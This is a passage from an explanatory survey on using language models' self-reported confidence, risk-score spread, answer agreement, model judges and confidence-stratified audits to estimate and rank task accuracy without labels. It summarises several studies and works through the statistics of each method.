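A steep slope on one kind of task doesn't guarantee that a model will rank different kinds of task well. Within LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's confidence didn't change with difficulty and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a slope of 0.91, yet Claude Haiku 3 orders 7 of the 10 pairs correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro orders 4.

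Fitting a straight line to each model's five points shows how large the offsets are. GPT-4o has a slope of 0.21, and its points scatter around the line by about 14 points of confidence. DeepSeek-R1 has a slope of 0.87 and a scatter of 8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slope of 0.94 and a scatter of 9 points. For GPT-4o, these values give a 58 percent chance of correctly ordering two tasks that differ by 20 points.

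The two steep slopes depend almost entirely on LifeEval. Without it, they fall to −0.11 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o's slope falls to 0.04. Five data points are too few to estimate either the slope or the scatter precisely. But offsets of 8 to 14 points suggest that the 5 points assumed above may be optimistic for tasks that differ in format and subject.

### How the answer format changes the ranking

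Some of the scatter may come from the prompts. On BoolQ, Michael and colleagues asked for a single number, the probability that the answer was correct. On the three multiple-choice sets, they asked for a probability for each option and took the highest as the model's confidence. Any probability the model gives to the other options lowers that number, whereas the BoolQ prompt lets the model state its confidence without considering the alternative.

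The results fit this explanation. All 11 models were 8 to 15 points more accurate on the reading questions than on BoolQ, yet all 11 were more confident on BoolQ. But nobody ran BoolQ with a probability for each option, so the effect of the format is untested.

Faulty questions are another possible cause. Eight of the 11 models scored between 82.9 and 86.1 percent on BoolQ, which could mean that some of its questions have ambiguous or wrong official answers. Such questions would lower accuracy without giving a model any reason to state lower confidence.

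Comparing only the three multiple-choice sets removes differences in format, but the result is no better, with 20 of 33 pairs in the right order. In ten of the 13 mistakes, the accuracies are less than 2.5 points apart. In the other three, GPT-4o and both Llama models were more confident on the logic questions than on the reading questions, although their accuracy on logic was 50 to 57 points lower.

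Claude Haiku 3's mean confidence ranks the same two tasks correctly, but only by luck. Its accuracy was 59 points lower on logic than on reading, while its mean confidence was 67.4 percent on logic and 67.5 percent on reading. With 86 logic questions, sampling error alone could have reversed the confidence ranking.

### Ranking 316 prediction tasks

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of forecasts that need no labels. Their tasks ask a model to predict a yes-or-no outcome from one row of a table, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether a taxi ride in Bogotá will be long, or whether a mushroom is poisonous. They converted up to 1,000 rows from each of 31 public datasets into text and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

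For each row, the researchers calculated the model's probability of a "yes" from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and called this the risk score. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to state its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then created 285 more tasks, for a total of 316, by hiding a different column of the table and asking the model to predict that column instead.

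They measured success by AUC, the same statistic as AUROC, but here it describes how well the risk scores separate "yes" rows from "no" rows, not right answers from wrong ones. AUC also differs from accuracy, so these results don't translate directly into a confidence slope.

On the 31 main tasks, GPT-4o-mini's AUC ranged from 0.43, worse than chance, to 0.91. Only 19 percent of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. So a user who found that the model predicted income well from census data would have little reason to expect it to predict travel time well from the same data.

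Good calibration didn't imply good performance on the task either. When GPT-4o classified Turkish rice grains by variety, its expected calibration error was only 4.5 points, but its AUC was 0.495, no better than chance. When it predicted which customers would open a bank deposit, its calibration error was 45.5 points and its AUC was 0.848.

Ren and colleagues compared eight ways to forecast a task's AUC without using that task's labels. The table groups the main ones.

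| Forecast | How well it predicted AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's rating of itself, from a description of the task | Somewhat for GPT-4o, not at all for the smaller models |
| Average stated confidence over the rows | Well for GPT-4o, weakly for the other three |
| Standard deviation of the risk scores | Best of all eight for every model |
| Average AUC on other columns of the same table | Poorly for every model |

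Average stated confidence, the forecast the law firm would use, therefore worked for the most capable of the four models. This matches the earlier finding that models differ greatly in how much their confidence responds to difficulty. It also means a user can't assume the forecast works for a model it hasn't been tested on.

The spread of the risk scores accounted for 60.5 percent of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o ($R^2 = 0.605$) and 27.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures can be turned into rankings. If forecast and outcome follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of pairs in the right order is

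$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

That puts 78 percent of pairs in the right order for GPT-4o and 67 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. These estimates are imprecise because there are only 31 datasets. A 95 percent interval for Llama's $R^2$ runs from about 0.04 to 0.54, so its ranking could be barely better than chance or nearly as good as GPT-4o's.

This result likely occurs because models often fail by giving nearly the same prediction for every row. Such a model can't separate the rows, whatever its average confidence. But a wide spread of predictions doesn't prove success, since varied predictions can also be wrong, and Ren and colleagues report clear exceptions.

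The spread of a model's risk scores still helps to screen out tasks it predicts poorly. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.72 across all 316 tasks, and 0.84 on those where its risk scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4.

The researchers also trained a program to predict AUC from the full distribution of risk scores, testing it only on datasets it had not seen. This improved the forecasts further, especially for Llama. The program learned a different pattern for each model, so a rule learned on one model may fail on another. High AUC was associated with scores close to 0 or 1 for GPT-4o-mini, but with scores spread over a broad range for Llama.

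The best forecast in this study uses risk scores computed from the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The method also needs a fixed pair of outcomes. The spread of stated confidence was one of the seven other forecasts, and it did worse. Ren and colleagues used one prompt format without step-by-step reasoning, and they recommend using the forecasts to choose promising tasks, not to replace checking against labels.

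### An earlier attempt with token probabilities

Researchers worked on this problem before it was common to ask models to state their confidence as a number. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the accuracy of four early open models, from the OPT and LLaMA families, when given three to five worked examples of each task. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its answer.

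For each dataset, they sorted these probabilities from lowest to highest and recorded the values at regular intervals as a "confidence profile". They then trained a small program, the meta-model, on datasets with known accuracy to predict a new dataset's accuracy from its profile. They tested it on 91 datasets in 12 combinations of model and question collection.

The meta-model beat every simpler method in 8 of the 12 combinations. On average, its estimates were as good as those from labelling 40 examples of the new task. But no method was reliable in every combination.

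Plain average confidence, one of the simpler methods, applied to the eight combinations with multiple-choice questions. Its average error was 5 to 13 points of accuracy. Ignoring confidence and guessing the average accuracy of the known datasets did better in four of the eight. So even when confidence came from token probabilities, its average alone was often no more useful than a guess based on past results.

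Fu and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models, partly because tuning might harm calibration. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about the chat and reasoning models that most people now use, but their method of learning from a whole profile is similar to the one Ren and colleagues used two years later.

### Keeping the prompt fixed

A user can reduce offsets by asking for confidence in exactly the same way on every task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held a model's answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again with reworded but equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, depending on the model and prompt.

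Some of these changes may cancel when averaged over a dataset, so mean confidence could shift by less. But if they mostly went in one direction, changing the wording between tasks would create offsets about as large as the 5 points assumed in the worked example. With one fixed prompt, any shift that affects all tasks equally becomes part of $a$ and does not affect the ranking.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* gives some support for this. Asking for confidence on a percentage scale instead of the original one shifted the overall figures but not the pattern of differences between datasets.

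A fixed prompt can't remove offsets that come from the tasks, such as subjects on which a model always states high confidence. The user should also keep the answer format the same where possible, and count the replies that contain no usable number. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". If such replies are more common on hard tasks, dropping them raises mean confidence on the tasks where it should be low.

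The prompt also affects the slope. Xu and colleagues' answer-free prompt gave GPT-4o a slope of at least 0.61 between high-school biology and expert chemistry. With offsets of 5 points, that slope would put two tasks 20 points apart in the right order about 96 percent of the time. But nobody has measured the offsets under that prompt across many tasks, and if they grew in proportion to the slope, the ranking would not improve.

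### Fitting the line with a few labelled tasks

A user who has labels for some tasks can plot the model's accuracy on those tasks against its mean confidence and fit the line. The fit shows whether the slope is steep enough to be useful, and the scatter around the line gives an estimate of $t$.

Detecting a shallow slope takes more than a handful of labelled tasks. If accuracies vary by 20 points and offsets by 5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.13 with five tasks and 0.06 with twenty, so a user with only five couldn't tell a slope of 0.18 from zero.

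The labelled tasks should also resemble the new ones. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) trained programs on MMLU-Pro to predict from the text of a question whether a small model would answer it correctly. Their average AUROC was 0.66 on MMLU-Pro but fell to 0.55, close to chance, on TriviaQA. The average log-probability of the model's own words, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and 0.78 on TriviaQA.

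Those programs learned from the wording of questions, and a line with two parameters can fit far fewer patterns specific to one dataset. But its level and slope can still differ between kinds of task, which is why the LifeEval line didn't fit the whole collection of question sets.

### Using agreement or a second model in place of labels

Another option is to replace correctness with something the user can observe without labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask a model each question twice and record whether its answers agree. They then fit a rising step function that maps a confidence score to the rate of agreement. Across nine reasoning models and five tasks, this substantially reduced calibration error measured against the correct answers, which the method does not use.

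For ranking tasks, this is close to using the agreement rate directly, because the fitted function has the same average as the agreement it was fitted to. The mathematical guarantee covers only the chance that another answer would agree, not the chance that the answer is correct. A model that repeats the same mistake on every attempt looks certain, and a task with many such mistakes has a large positive offset.

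On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, one model made nine errors, and in four of them three further samples all gave the same wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. Agreement between samples was also worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 compared with 0.94 to 0.96.

A second model could also judge the answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied how many human labels this would save. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, including a share $h$ of the correct ones and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

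$$A = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

The user needs human labels to estimate $h$ and $f$, and when $h$ and $f are close together, small errors in either cause large errors in the accuracy estimate. A judge that accepts nearly everything can seem accurate because most answers are right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly.

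Choi and colleagues tested 56 model-judge pairs on each of two benchmarks. Even under ideal assumptions, using the judge reduced the number of labels needed for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a test with images.

### Checking a sample chosen by confidence

A few labels for each new task can rank tasks more reliably than many confidence statements. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60 percent on one task and 80 percent on another. If the user checks ten random answers from each and compares the scores, the chance of ranking the tasks correctly is about 84 percent. Using stated confidence on 500 items, with a slope of 0.18 and offsets of 5 points, the chance is 69 percent, which is what only two or three labels per task would give. At a slope of 0.90, stated confidence is as reliable as about 64 labels per task.

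Stated confidence can still help the user decide which answers to check. In confidence-stratified auditing, Choi and colleagues divide a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and have people check a random sample from each group. They then weight each group's accuracy by its share of all answers:

$$\hat A = \sum_j \pi_j \hat A_j ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$ and $\hat A_j$ is the accuracy of the checked sample. The method works even if the stated numbers are badly calibrated, because it uses them only to form the groups. That matters for current models. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models they tested were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 points.

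It is essential to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the answers. Suppose 7,000 of 8,000 answers have high confidence and are 85 percent correct, while the other 1,000 are 50 percent correct. If the user checks 100 from each group and averages the two results equally, the estimate is 67.5 percent. Weighting them by group size gives 80.6 percent, the true accuracy.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, of which GPT-5.5 got 80.5 percent right. They simulated audits with 200 labels, repeating each one 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 points when they took equal numbers from each group, but 2.46 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. GPT-5.5 stated high confidence on most questions, so equal sampling used too many labels on small groups with low confidence.

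The gain over random sampling is modest. With 200 labels drawn at random from all the answers, the typical error would be about 2.8 points, and reaching 2.46 points would take about 250 labels. Using confidence therefore saved about 50 labels, but a poor choice of sample sizes made the audit much less accurate than one that ignored confidence.

An audit, unlike a ranking by mean confidence, becomes more accurate as the user checks more answers, because the offsets don't affect its estimate. If the accuracy estimates for two tasks each had an error of 2.46 points, and the true accuracies differed by 5 points, the audit would order the tasks correctly about 92 percent of the time. The study used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the error would be larger where the people checking answers make mistakes.
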